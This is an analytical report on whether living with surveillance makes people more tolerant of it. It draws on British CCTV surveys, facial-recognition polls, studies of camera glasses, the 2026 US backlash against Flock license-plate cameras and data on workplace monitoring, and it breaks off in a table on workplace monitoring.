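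Reports of abuse can give opponents of monitoring a new argument. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, a study of 33 moral issues and survey data from 94 societies, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) proposed that moral norms change because of arguments based on concerns about harm, fairness and liberty. Both supporters and opponents of monitoring can make such arguments. A burglary victim can appeal to harm, and so can a driver whom the police stop by mistake. If the theory is right, a well-documented abuse could lower tolerance of monitoring even while cameras continue to spread.

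For exposure to change what people accept, they must hear about the abuse and see what they could do about it. Snowden's leaks led to demonstrations in the United States and Germany. The British public reacted much less, although the documents showed that British intelligence had played a prominent role.

### Was the early fear a mistake?

Selinger and Rhee argue in *Normalizing Surveillance* that changing privacy norms could weaken people's ability to judge surveillance for themselves. They consider this a reason to worry about the current change, even though definitions of privacy have always changed. If widespread surveillance makes people favor surveillance, their approval is partly a result of the surveillance they are judging. They will also object less when surveillance expands again, and that expansion will make them favor it even more. Selinger and Rhee see the present as a transitional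 moment because AI allows automated monitoring and analysis in real time.

The experiments support parts of this argument. Laurin found that people can come to view a new reality more favorably without learning anything that justifies it, and the gift-card study showed that an arbitrary starting point can change what people will give up for privacy. But neither effect is known to last more than a few days. People who get used to monitoring or resign themselves to it can stop objecting without coming to approve of it, and Deutchman and colleagues found that how common a practice was had little effect on people's own moral views. The evidence that exposure can reduce objections is therefore stronger than the evidence that it typically produces approval.

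The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, gives a more comforting account. It describes a "privacy panic cycle," in which fear rises when a technology is new and falls as people use and understand it. For example, early portable Kodak cameras alarmed people, but today most people carry a camera in their pocket. On this view, people stop worrying because their fears were exaggerated, and governments should not rush to regulate.

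ITIF's *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* compares surveys from different years. In 2005, 15 percent of respondents agreed with employers using cameras to catch staff who steal, and 43 percent disagreed. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey of Americans, 54 percent found workplace cameras acceptable and 24 percent did not. In 2004, 52 percent worried about how much information supermarkets collected. In 2016, 32 percent called it unacceptable to trade shopping data for loyalty card discounts. ITIF concedes that the surveys used different methods. The supermarket questions also differ because the first measured worry and the second measured acceptance, and a shopper can worry about a loyalty card and still accept it.

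ITIF also notes that in Pew's survey people accepted familiar technologies, such as workplace cameras, more readily than newer ones, such as smart thermostats. But a thermostat that records when people come and go is in their home, where they may expect more privacy than at work. Acceptance also depends on who does the monitoring. *Invasive Yet Inevitable?* (Paik, Mays and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 1,587 Americans, found that respondents were more comfortable with public officials and airlines using invasive technologies for safety than with private companies using data for research. The age of a technology may explain little once researchers account for where it is used and who uses it.

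Early fear can also fade because it led to protections. When Street View returned to Germany in 2023, the calm may have been partly due to people's right to have their homes blurred, which dated from the 2010 debate. ITIF would count the episode as a panic that passed, although the fear had helped create the conditions that allowed people to relax.

Rhee and Selinger's account and ITIF's both fit a pattern in which concern rises and then falls, so a fall in concern doesn't show which account is right. A better test would separate exposure to cameras from evidence about their harms. The table compares three kinds of town and shows how residents' fear should change over ten years.

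| Town | If the early fear was mistaken | If exposure itself makes people tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Has cameras, and no abuse comes to light | Fear fades | Fear fades |
| Has cameras, and residents learn of repeated abuse | Fear stays or grows | Fear fades once the scandal has passed |
| Has no cameras, but residents learn that they did no harm elsewhere | Fear fades | Fear stays |

Researchers cannot distinguish the two explanations by surveying towns of the first kind, however long the surveys run. Towns of the second kind depend on a scandal, which researchers cannot plan. They could set up the third comparison themselves by giving some residents of a town without cameras a reliable account of another town's experience and surveying them again a few months later.

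## Do people get used to cameras in the street?

Britain installed many street cameras early, so researchers there could question people before and after the cameras arrived. Under a program announced in 1998, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, offered £170 million for 684 closed-circuit television (CCTV) projects. Gill and Spriggs (2005), in *Assessing the impact of CCTV*, evaluated 13 of them for the Home Office and found that few planners had asked whether the cameras would work. People credited CCTV with the arrests of two-year-old James Bulger's murderers in 1993 and the Brixton nail bomber in 1999, and assumed that more of it would be good.

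Gill and Spriggs surveyed people in nine residential areas and three town or city centers. They spoke to 4,427 people before installation and 4,339 people 14 to 20 months later, usually about a year after the cameras went live. Each time, they also questioned more than 2,200 people in similar areas outside the projects, as controls.

### Support before and after

The table shows how many people were very or fairly happy about having cameras in their area. For most of the residential areas, it also shows how many expected the cameras to reduce crime and how many later thought they had. The changes are simple subtractions, and those for Shire Town and Area F differ from the ones Gill and Spriggs printed.

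| Area | Happy about cameras, before | Happy about cameras, after | Change in points | Expected less crime, before | Thought crime had fallen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 89.2% | 68.9% | −20.3 | 77.9% | 44.3% |
| Shire Town | 93.0% | 79.7% | −13.3 | not asked | not asked |
| Westcap Estate | 88.0% | 78.5% | −9.5 | 81.4% | 55.1% |
| Eastcap Estate | 80.4% | 72.0% | −8.4 | not reported | not reported |
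| Area E | 96.0% | 88.5% | −7.5 | 80.0% | 40.8% |
| Area F | 95.0% | 89.8% | −5.2 | 78.9% | 35.0% |
| City Outskirts | 93.5% | 90.8% | −2.7 | 78.1% | 48.6% |
| Area B | 95.2% | 92.9% | −2.3 | 81.2% | 27.1% |
| Northern Estate | 79.0% | 77.0% | −2.0 | 81.7% | 69.7% |
| Southcap Estate | 93.0% | 91.6% | −1.4 | 79.7% | 65.8% |
| North City | 95.8% | 95.7% | −0.1 | not asked | not asked |
| South City | 78.5% | 81.2% | +2.7 | not asked | not asked |

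Support fell in 11 of the 12 areas, although some of the falls are too small to mean much. The average went from about 90 percent to 84 percent. Area A had the largest fall, but its size is the least certain because only 114 people there answered the first survey and 110 the second. Allowing for sampling error, support there could have fallen by about 10 to 31 points. More than two-thirds of Area A's residents were still happy about the cameras.

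If people simply came to favor whatever monitoring already existed, support should have risen. Area A fits that idea particularly badly. It had 173 cameras per square kilometer, compared with 26 in Area F, and 97 percent of the people surveyed in Area A had noticed them. Laurin found that attitudes improved within days of a change, so support may have risen briefly when the cameras went live, but any such rise had faded by the second survey.

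The results don't seem to reflect a privacy backlash either. About 17 percent of respondents had worried about civil liberties before the cameras arrived, and that share then fell by two to seven percentage points in most areas. Some people may have got used to the cameras in the limited sense of finding them less intrusive than they had feared, but approval of the cameras fell over the same period.

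### "Not as good as we thought"

Gill and Spriggs concluded that support fell because the cameras had disappointed people. In the first survey, about 80 percent of residents expected less crime. In the second, between 27 and 70 percent thought crime had fallen. Residents had also misjudged how the cameras would change their own behavior. On average, 15 percent said that cameras would let them go to places they avoided, but in the residential areas only 2 to 7 percent later said they had done so. Gill, Bryan and Allen (2007), in *Public Perceptions of CCTV in Residential Areas*, analyzed eight of the residential areas and similarly concluded that residents had supported the cameras because they believed cameras would deter criminals.

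The disappointment was reasonable. Crime fell significantly more than in the control area in only two of the 13 systems with crime data, and something else could explain the fall in one of those two. The cameras did not reassure people much either. On Westcap Estate, the share of people who worried about crime was 19 points higher among those who knew about the cameras than among those who did not. This may be because cautious people are quicker to spot cameras, but seeing a camera may also make residents think their street is dangerous.

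People seem to have learned something from living with cameras that made them like cameras less. Their support had depended on results, as it did for many people in Dencik and Cable's focus groups.

However, disappointment does not explain the differences in support between areas very well. In Area B, the share of residents who believed the cameras reduced crime fell from 81 to 27 percent, the largest drop of any area, yet 93 percent were still happy to have them. Across the eight areas with both figures, the correlation between lost faith and lost support is only about 0.15, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Many people evidently liked having cameras even when they doubted the cameras did any good, perhaps because they noticed no downside.

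The study has two other weaknesses. Gill and Spriggs used the control areas to judge changes in crime and fear, but they reported support only for places that got cameras. Support for CCTV may have been falling everywhere, in which case the new cameras did not cause the decline. Lower support also doesn't mean that people refuse to tolerate the cameras, since a resident who thinks the council wasted its money may still not want the camera taken down.

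Support can also look high because of the questions that come first in a survey. In Glasgow in the 1990s, the criminologist Jason Ditton found that people were more favorable to street cameras after questions about crime, and less favorable after questions about civil liberties. Gill and Spriggs asked about crime and cameras in the same survey, which may have raised support in both rounds. This would have less effect on the change between rounds, as long as the questionnaire stayed the same.

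### Cameras that recognize faces

The cameras that Gill and Spriggs studied depended on people to watch the screens, and six of the 13 control rooms had no staff for part of the day. Live facial recognition removes the need for people to watch the screens. *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (McDonald, 2026) reports that by May 2026, 13 police forces were using it and the government wanted every force to have it.

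The best evidence on how British attitudes are changing comes from two surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute. Their *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports the first, which covered more than 4,000 adults in November 2022. The second, two years later, asked 3,513 people about eight uses of AI, six of which had been in the first survey. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that people saw about as much benefit as before in most of these six uses but had become more concerned. Benefits outweighed concerns for five of the six uses in the first survey but for only three in the second, one of them police facial recognition. The share who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 to 72 percent.

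Modhvadia's *How do people feel about AI?* reports that both surveys used random samples, the first from Great Britain and the second from the whole United Kingdom. Northern Ireland has only about 3 percent of the UK's population, so adding it could not have produced a change as large as the rise from 44 to 59 percent in concern about software that assesses welfare claims. A bigger problem is that ChatGPT arrived between the two surveys and made AI a constant subject of news. People may have grown more worried about AI in general, even if their views on being scanned in the street did not change.

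Most people had no experience of being scanned. In January 2025 the Home Office surveyed 3,920 people in England and Wales for *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), and only 422 had seen or heard of their local police using the technology. The rest could hardly have got used to it, so their answers reflect what they thought of the idea, much like answers in the first round of the CCTV surveys, when hopes for the cameras were high.

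In the Home Office survey, 64 percent supported police use of facial recognition and 11 percent opposed it. Among those who trusted the police completely, 81 percent were in favor, compared with 30 percent of those who did not trust them at all. Tolerance could therefore rise or fall with the reputation of the police, even if the number of cameras stayed the same. Some supporters may also assume the rules are stricter than they are. A 2025 survey of more than 2,000 adults by King's College London's Policy Institute and the civil liberties group Liberty found that many people did not know how little regulation there was.

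Black and Asian people are more wary of police facial recognition than the public as a whole. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's second survey, 57 percent of Black people and 52 percent of Asian people were concerned about it, compared with 39 percent of the public. Both groups were also more likely to worry about false accusations.

Ditton's point about wording applies here too. When the Home Office described a police van scanning a crowd for suspects, with an officer checking each match before approaching anyone, 88 percent found it at least sometimes acceptable. That is 24 points more than the share who said they supported police facial recognition in general. McDonald reports that when the polling company Opinium asked about dangers in 2026, more than three in five people feared that the technology would wrongly implicate them, and almost 60 percent saw it as a step toward a surveillance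 state. A person could easily have given the favorable answer and the fearful one on the same day, so these polls don't show that the public turned against facial recognition in the little more than a year between them.

Comparisons with older polls have the same problem. The Home Office cites a 2019 survey in which about 70 percent supported facial recognition in criminal investigations. In 2025, 64 percent supported its use "in policing", but policing covers much more than investigating crimes. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives a similar warning about comparing its own research with the 2019 survey. Together, the British polls are not good evidence that people have become more tolerant of facial recognition as police use has grown, and they don't show a collapse in support either.

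### Cameras on other people's faces

Passers-by can now monitor a street in ways that once required a camera on a pole. With Google Glass, a headset that early users could buy from 2013, Google tried to persuade the public to accept wearable cameras. Some bars banned it, people mocked its wearers, and Google stopped selling it to consumers in January 2015.

Later products look like ordinary glasses, and they have sold far better. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 2 million pairs of Ray-Ban Meta glasses have been sold. These sales don't show that the norm is weakening, because they reflect only buyers' choices. The people in front of the glasses have made no such choice, and they get less warning than they would from someone holding up a phone to film.

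Wang and colleagues asked 232 people in China who used or might use camera glasses ("wearers") and 293 bystanders to imagine six situations, such as a stranger recording in a gym. Bystanders were more concerned about privacy, averaging 5.07 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.59 for wearers. Wearers who knew the glasses better were less concerned, but bystanders' concern was about equally high however familiar they were with the technology, so the gap between the groups was widest among people who knew the glasses best.

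If familiarity works this way in general, whether people get used to a camera may depend on whether they control it. The ICO's research is consistent with this. It found that 65 percent of participants were comfortable with facial recognition, but many people in its focus groups linked their comfort with such technologies to everyday uses such as unlocking a phone. People who are comfortable with facial recognition on their own phone may not accept it on a police van.

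The Chinese evidence is thin, though. Wang and colleagues questioned each person only once, so they could not tell whether anyone's concern fell over time. People who buy the glasses and learn about them may never have worried much about privacy. The researchers also recruited the wearers through enthusiast groups and the bystanders through university mailing lists. Only 4.4 percent of the bystanders, or about 13 people, had ever used camera glasses, so few of them knew the glasses well.

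Between 65 and 90 percent of bystanders, depending on the situation, said they would do something to protect themselves, usually by avoiding the camera. At most 13 percent said they would complain to anyone in authority. Such answers may not match what people actually do, as with the British residents who wrongly predicted where they would walk once CCTV arrived. Bystanders were most willing to put up with recording in a work meeting, where 35 percent said they would accept it passively, compared with 10 to 15 percent in most other settings. Wang and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to resist being recorded at work.

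In Britain, campaigners are trying to stop smart glasses before people get used to them. The Liberal Democrats want to limit sales to people with impaired vision, and their spokesperson Anna Sabine warned that Christmas sales could make the glasses mainstream (Self, *Lib Dems*, 2026). *UK Parliament bans smart glasses over privacy concerns* (Emirates 24|7, 2026) reported on December 3 that Parliament had banned wearable cameras, including those in pin badges and some earbuds. The ban presumably covers only Parliament's own premises, since ministers had recently said they were still "looking into options" for wider restrictions. It exempts mobile phones, which also have cameras but which everyone in the building already carries.

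As with Street View, far more people seem to disapprove of being filmed by strangers than take the trouble to object. In a poll of 6,444 adults in February, some 70 percent thought it should be illegal to film strangers in public without their consent and share the result on social media, while 15 percent thought it should be legal (YouGov, 2026). When YouGov asked in March about a ban on smart glasses in public spaces, 49 percent supported one, according to Stop Smart Glasses' campaign website, *Smart glasses are destroying your right to privacy*. Yet the campaign's petition for a ban on selling the glasses had only 5,399 signatures shortly before it was due to close.

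YouGov repeated the March question word for word in *Would you support or oppose a ban on smart glasses in public* (2026), published on December 3. People were answering just as Parliament's ban and the Liberal Democrats' campaign were in the news, so a rise in support for a ban since March might reflect the headlines. A fall despite the coverage would suggest that people were getting used to the glasses.

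### Could these surveys detect a slow change?

Norms may take decades to drift, and none of these studies covers more than about two years, so a slow change would be very hard to detect. When researchers survey 400 people before and 400 after, and about 90 percent are supportive, chance alone can shift the result by around 4 points. Acceptance would take about 14 years to rise that much if it grew by 0.3 points a year, as in the earlier invented example of younger generations replacing older ones.

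The British surveys also began late. Six of the 14 CCTV systems modernized or extended existing cameras, and support in the 12 areas averaged 90 percent before the new cameras arrived, so it could not have risen by more than 10 points. If living with cameras had made Britons more tolerant, much of the change could have happened before Gill and Spriggs's first survey.

In the Home Office survey, people who were 16 to 34 in January 2025 were significantly more likely to oppose police use of facial recognition, while people aged 55 and over were significantly more likely to support it. The younger group grew up after cameras had spread through British towns, so this is indirect evidence against the simplest generational explanation, that growing up with cameras makes people tolerant of them. But younger people may oppose facial recognition because they trust the police less or fear crime less,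 regardless of whether they grew up with cameras.

A more direct test would be to repeat the old questions in the 12 areas and their controls, then ask about software that searches the footage for faces, which the original surveys did not cover.

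## Why did Americans turn against license-plate cameras?

Americans' tolerance of license-plate cameras seems to have fallen within about a year, after the cameras had spread to most of the country. Britain developed license-plate readers in the mid-1970s for terrorism investigations, according to *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), but Flock Safety, a company started in 2017, put them on so many American streets. Flock first sold them to homeowners' associations, according to the analytics firm Infegy. By July 2026, Flock claimed to have more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states.

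### What an officer can look up

A Flock camera records each car's plate, make and color, along with the place and time. An officer who enters a plate can find out where the car has been over days or weeks, including in distant towns whose police share their cameras.

When agencies share camera access, drivers' exposure can rise without new cameras or any change drivers would notice. Dallas has 670 Flock cameras. According to Officer.com's *Poll*, outside agencies ran over 41 percent more searches that included those cameras in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while Dallas police searched about as often as before.

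For years few people objected, partly because few knew much about the cameras. The San Diego Police Department's *Crime & Tech* (2023) reports a survey of 914 residents in which 42 percent said police plate readers would make them feel safer and 13 percent said less safe. Only 45 percent were familiar with plate readers, while 77 percent were familiar with cameras in public spaces. In October 2025, a blogger still wondered why suburbs objected so little and guessed that fear of crime was one reason (Legally Sociable, *Opposition to Flock cameras and which communities will end up keeping them*, 2026). In a television report on OPB, Chrisanna Elser recalled thinking, "eh, big deal, it's up there."

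### From immigration searches to stalking cases

Many of the early campaigns were about immigration. Michigan Public (2026) reported in February that as President Trump's crackdown escalated, residents of various cities feared that local plate data was helping federal agents find people to deport. *How to Fight Deployment of Flock* (2026), by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), says many people recoiled on learning that Flock had shared local data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In December 2025, the city council of Flagstaff, Arizona, voted unanimously to cancel its contract, according to the ACLU. Abortion was another concern. In 2025, police looking for a Texas woman who had had an abortion searched cameras in Columbus, Ohio, according to a news story cited in Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026).

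In summer 2026, news reports increasingly described police officers spying on people they knew. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports that an officer in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, used the system more than 40 times to track a former partner. A grand jury in Lufkin, Texas, indicted an officer on 100 felony charges. TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras* reports that police arrested at least three officers after a USA Today investigation. The technology also made mistakes. An audit in Los Angeles found that police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock wrongly flagged their cars as stolen.

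According to *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026), more than 200 cities and counties have ended Flock contracts since 2021, more than 90 of them in August alone. These counts come from Secure Justice, a digital rights nonprofit, whose *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes suspensions, so the August figure may slightly overstate cancellations. On August 28, Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, barred state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. Three days later, Florida's transportation department banned all plate readers from state highways. Governor Ron DeSantis, also a Republican, had said that a drive to a convenience store was "none of the government's damn business."

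Some cities then quit because of their state government rather than their residents. Plano, Texas, switched its cameras off after Abbott's order, and Panama City, Florida, canceled because the cameras had to be removed from the roadside. Others quit because their neighbors had. Richmond, Virginia, called the system "less useful" now that other governments had stopped using it. A shared network becomes less useful with each town that leaves, which may help explain why the cancellations came so suddenly.

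By September the cameras were an issue in the midterm elections. *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* (Rankin, 2026) reports that both candidates for governor of Pennsylvania supported a ban and both in Wisconsin wanted limits. Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate in Wisconsin, had said in April that he didn't know what Flock cameras were. Trump backed the cameras.

On November 3, League City, Texas, asked voters whether its police should "continue using automated license plate reader cameras." They voted no by 25,436 to 21,673, or 54 to 46 percent, according to unofficial results (Percival, *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*, 2026). The vote was advisory, but the council had promised to act on it. A month later Flock, which makes the cameras, announced that it was cutting nearly 400 jobs, 28 percent of its workforce, after growing more slowly than it expected (ABC News,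 *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards*, 2026).

### Did the public change its mind?

The most direct evidence comes from a YouGov survey of 20,000 people, which The Washington Post obtained in 2026. In the survey, 46 percent opposed Flock's cameras in their communities and 38 percent favored them, whereas a majority had favored them the year before. Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* repeats these figures from TechCrunch, which took them from the Post.

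If YouGov asked the same question both times, support fell by more than 12 points. But Slashdot's account doesn't give the wording of either question, so the comparison is uncertain. People might well view "license-plate readers" more favorably than the cameras of a company in the news for stalking cases, or support police using them somewhere more than having them on their own street. The direction of the change is easier to trust than its size, because the cancellations, the candidates' positions and the League City vote also suggest that support fell.

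In September 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 8,832 adults about local governments giving plate data to federal agencies for immigration enforcement. Forty percent were in favor and 45 percent were against, assuming YouGov listed the answers in its usual order, from strong support to strong opposition. If so, federal access was already unpopular when most people reportedly accepted the cameras themselves.

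### Opposed to the cameras, but not to keeping them

The National Policing Institute, a research organization, surveyed 1,435 adults and published the results in September 2026. Its *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* reports that 54.4 percent opposed police use of plate readers in their community, 34.6 percent favored it and 11 percent were undecided. Yet only a third of respondents wanted to end existing programs. Police1's *Survey* reports that 60.4 percent would keep them, 44.8 percent with new restrictions and 15.6 percent as they are.

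At least 14.8 percent of respondents (54.4 plus 60.4, minus 100), or more than a quarter of the opponents, both opposed plate readers and wanted to keep existing programs. This looks like a status quo effect, in which people judge the cameras more favorably because they are already there.

But the second question also included an option that the first did not. Someone who dislikes plate readers under today's rules can oppose them on the first question and choose "keep, with new restrictions" on the second, even if it makes no difference to them that the cameras are already in place. A cleaner test would offer everyone the same options, asking a random half whether a town should install the cameras and the other half whether it should keep them. League City voted on whether to continue using its cameras, so any status quo effect should have favored keeping them, but most voters still said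 no.

Support depended far more on what the police use the cameras for. NPI found that 88.3 percent accepted using them to find missing or abducted children, and more than 80 percent accepted using them to investigate violent crimes or recover stolen cars. Only 17.7 percent accepted using them to monitor protests. The camera takes the same picture of the car in each case, but for a different purpose, and that difference would matter under Nissenbaum's theory. A town that installs cameras to find children therefore doesn't have its residents' approval for every use of them.

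Younger people were more opposed. Among people aged 25 to 34, 67.6 percent opposed police use of plate readers, compared with 40.6 percent of those 65 and over. Generational drift predicts that younger people would be less opposed, because tolerance should rise as people who grew up with monitoring replace those who didn't. Navigator Research found a smaller gap in the same direction, with 57 percent of people aged 18 to 34 opposed and 50 percent of those 55 and over. The gap also seems to predate the backlash. In San Diego in 2023, 14 percent of people under 35 said plate readers would make them feel less safe, compared with 6 percent of those 55 and over.

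Still, this result doesn't directly test the effect of growing up with plate readers, because the youngest people in NPI's 25-to-34 group were about 16 when Flock started. They did grow up with phones and social media, so the result counts against the broader idea that a generation used to giving up data will accept whatever comes next. It could also reflect their age, in which case they may become more tolerant as they get older.

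NPI recruited its respondents from an opt-in online panel, so people with strong views may have been more likely to take part. It weighted the results to match the population by age, sex and race, but that can't correct for any unusual interest respondents had in the subject.

### How a vendor gets 78 percent

Companies that sell cameras have reported much higher support. LVT, which sells security systems with plate readers, hired The Harris Poll to survey 2,089 adults in March 2026. *Survey Shows Strong Support for Security Cameras and ALPR in Public Spaces* (Boucher, 2026) reports that 78 percent would feel safer parking in a lot with plate readers than in one without. Boucher, who works for LVT, concluded that the public had "largely resolved" whether surveillance belongs in public places, but the cancellations peaked two months later.

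The question was about people's own parked cars and a possible thief, and it did not mention a national database or police officers in other states. A driver can feel safer in a parking lot with cameras and still vote against cameras on the road. Of the same respondents, 67 percent also said that data on cars not under suspicion should be deleted within 30 days.

Hanwha Vision America, another vendor, reported that 77.9 percent of 1,000 adults supported plate readers. That total includes 34.8 percent who would support them only with strict rules, according to Winona Radio, so 43.1 percent supported them outright. Many people in NPI's survey also wanted restrictions, but its main question didn't offer conditional support as an option. Some people whom Hanwha would have counted as supporters therefore probably told NPI that they were opposed.

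The wording of a question can also push people toward opposing the cameras. After pollsters for Marquette told registered voters in Wisconsin that Flock had 120,000 cameras that let police and the company track vehicles, 63 percent called the cameras an unacceptable violation of privacy and 37 percent called them an important tool, according to Styf (2026), in *Poll*. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked whether fighting crime should require "putting everyone under constant surveillance," and 55 percent chose the statement that it should not. When it asked more plainly about police use, opponents led by 23 points with 17 percent unsure, or about 53 percent against and 30 percent in favor.

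CivicScience gave respondents a neutral option and found more support than opposition. When a poll leaves out that option, unsure respondents can lean either way.

| Survey, all from 2026 | What the question covered | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVT and Harris (Boucher) | Feeling safer in a parking lot with plate readers | 78% | not reported |
| Hanwha (Winona Radio) | Plate readers, counting support that depends on strict rules | 77.9% | not reported |
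| CivicScience | Plate readers "such as Flock Safety," with a neutral option | 43% | 36% |
| YouGov (Slashdot) | Flock's cameras in one's community | 38% | 46% |
| National Policing Institute | Police use of plate readers in one's community | 34.6% | 54.4% |
| Navigator Research, registered voters | Police use of Flock cameras | about 30% | about 53% |
| Marquette, Wisconsin voters (Styf) | An important tool or an unacceptable violation, after a description of the network | 37% | 63% |

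### Cameras, scandals, Washington or campaigners?

Something people heard about at the same time explains the backlash better than their experience of living with the cameras. British support for street cameras did fall after people had lived with them, mainly because the cameras disappointed them. But American towns installed plate readers at different times over nearly a decade, and dozens canceled in the same month. Experience alone would have produced a more gradual decline, starting in the towns that had the cameras longest.

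News of police abuse could explain the timing of the shift. By mid-September, 61 percent of the voters in Navigator Research's survey had heard about Flock cameras, more than had heard about upcoming cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance program. When voters chose their top three concerns from a list of eight, about a third picked the collection of data on people not suspected of a crime, and about as many picked the government's ability to track where people go every day. Only about 24 percent picked bad actors using the data to stalk people. The scandals may have mattered because people learned from them how the system worked, including when nobody was abusing it.

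NPI tested whether accurate but one-sided messages about plate readers would change people's policy preferences. The messages moved them by only 4.4 points in one direction and 3 in the other. News coverage could still have had an effect, since people had already read months of it by then, and a few sentences in a questionnaire are unlikely to affect them as much as a story about their own police.

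Distrust of the federal government explains how the backlash began better than how it later spread. Worry about ICE getting plate data divided NPI's respondents more than anything else it measured, with very liberal and conservative people 71.6 points apart. But that worry probably didn't drive the whole backlash, since 55 percent of Republicans told Navigator Research they were concerned about the cameras, and Texas and Florida imposed some of the broadest restrictions. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were the exception, with 46 percent in favor of the cameras and 40 percent opposed. Conservatives could also object to government tracking in general, for reasons unrelated to immigration.

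Flock blames campaigners, saying that it and its police customers were under "coordinated attack" (The Blaze, *License plate readers or surveillance?*). Opponents did campaign against the cameras. The ACLU published a guide to stopping them, and activists planned 30 protests across Georgia during the week of Flock's August conference. In Crystal, Minnesota, Brady O'Rourke blocked a camera's view a few times a week with a sign on a roof rake (Anderson 2026, *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*). Crystal's police gave up the system in September.

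Records of individual cancellations support the idea that organized objection mattered. The libertarian law firm Institute for Justice (2026) keeps a database with a short explanation for each one. Of its 30 entries for the first three weeks of October, 11 mention objections from residents, three mention misuse or a false arrest, and none mentions immigration enforcement. These are officials' explanations, though, and a council may give in to a few dozen angry people at a meeting even if most residents like the cameras. Pressure from a small group can't explain the result in League City, where more than 47,000 people voted.

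A wider hostility to technology companies may also have reduced support for the cameras. On the day League City voted, voters elsewhere favored limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Candidates and strategists told Rankin they saw the cameras and data centers as connected issues.

A panel study that had started by 2024, in towns with and without plate readers, could have separated these explanations. They predict different patterns:

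- If exposure caused the backlash, support should have fallen only in towns with cameras, and most in those that had them longest.
- If news of abuse caused it, support should have fallen in towns without cameras too, and fastest where the local police were in the news.
- If distrust of the federal government caused it, support should have fallen mostly among the president's opponents, and should recover under a president they trust.
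- If campaigning caused it, support should have fallen after a local group formed. But groups tend to form where people already object, which is the problem that made Alder look different from Birch.
- If people had turned against technology in general, they should have become equally wary of other AI products that had no scandal.

The best-supported explanation is that news coverage made people aware of a system they had barely noticed, and that campaigners turned their disapproval into cancellations. Somebody first had to discover the abuse. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said the company did not create police abuse but had built "the tools to find it." He had an obvious interest in saying so, but reporters would find much less abuse in a system that kept no record of who searched for whom.

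### Where the cameras went

Ending a contract does not always end the monitoring. Denver replaced Flock with Axon, the police supplier that also sells Draft One, under new rules, according to Axios. But Englewood, Colorado, rejected Axon's cameras when it canceled Flock's, and Albany, California, voted against replacement cameras from Motorola.

The Institute for Justice counted 284 cancellations between the start of 2025 and October 22, 2026, excluding places that only paused or changed suppliers. That is roughly 5 percent of the 6,000 communities where Flock has said it operates. The country still had more than 100,000 Flock cameras in November, according to Seets.

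Even after a town cancels its contract, the network may still record its residents. The city of Newburgh, New York, ended its contract, but the neighboring town of the same name still uses the cameras, so anyone who drives between them is still recorded. A city council's vote on police cameras also does not affect the companies and community groups that buy from Flock. Florida's ban covers state highways but not every local street.

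Flock Safety's *An Important Update on Our Team* says the company now plans to focus on drones and "responsible LPR" (license-plate readers). DeFlock The USA's *Flock Layoffs, Axon’s Growth* (2026) notes that Axon is still growing. Many people seem to object to plate readers whoever supplies them, since NPI asked about the devices in general and found about as much opposition as Navigator Research did when it named Flock. A change of supplier might still calm people who object mainly to Flock.

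## Do monitored workers come to accept it?

Unlike League City's voters, who could tell their police to stop using license-plate readers, employees who dislike their employer's monitoring rarely get a vote. They can complain, find ways around it or leave. Many people have worked under heavy monitoring for years, but staff surveys miss those who left and are therefore a poor guide to how everyone reacted.

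### What employers monitor

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries whether their firms had software to monitor any of seven things: whether tasks get done, working time, speed, location, fatigue or alertness, health and safety, and the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails. About 90 percent of firms in the United States had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 67 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 32 percent in Japan.

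Some of this software doesn't use AI, and a firm presumably counts even if it monitors only a few of its staff. European firms were more likely to record hours and completed tasks than to collect location data, health information or the content of calls. American firms were less reluctant to collect such data. About 55 percent of them monitored workers' conversations, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.

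Workers report a lot of monitoring, though less than managers do. *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) presents results from a July 2024 YouGov survey of 1,273 American workers.

| What the employer monitors, at least some of the time | Share of US workers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Use of work phones, tablets or computers | 52.1% of those who regularly use them |
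| Workers on camera | 44.6% |
| Productivity | 36.8% |
| Location | 26.6% |
| Any of these | 68.5% |

Some workers may not know they are monitored, because employers often don't have to tell them, and others may assume they are monitored when they aren't.

In a European Commission (2025) survey of more than 70,000 people in all 27 EU member states, 37 percent of workers said their employers used AI or other tools to monitor working hours. About a quarter worked under software that allocates tasks or assesses performance, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*.

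### More stress, about the same satisfaction

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. The team published a later version in 2022, and its figures may differ. The table shows the correlation between being monitored and each outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
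|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that privacy was invaded | 4 | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Stress and strain | 21 | 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Performance of assigned tasks | 26 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.19 |
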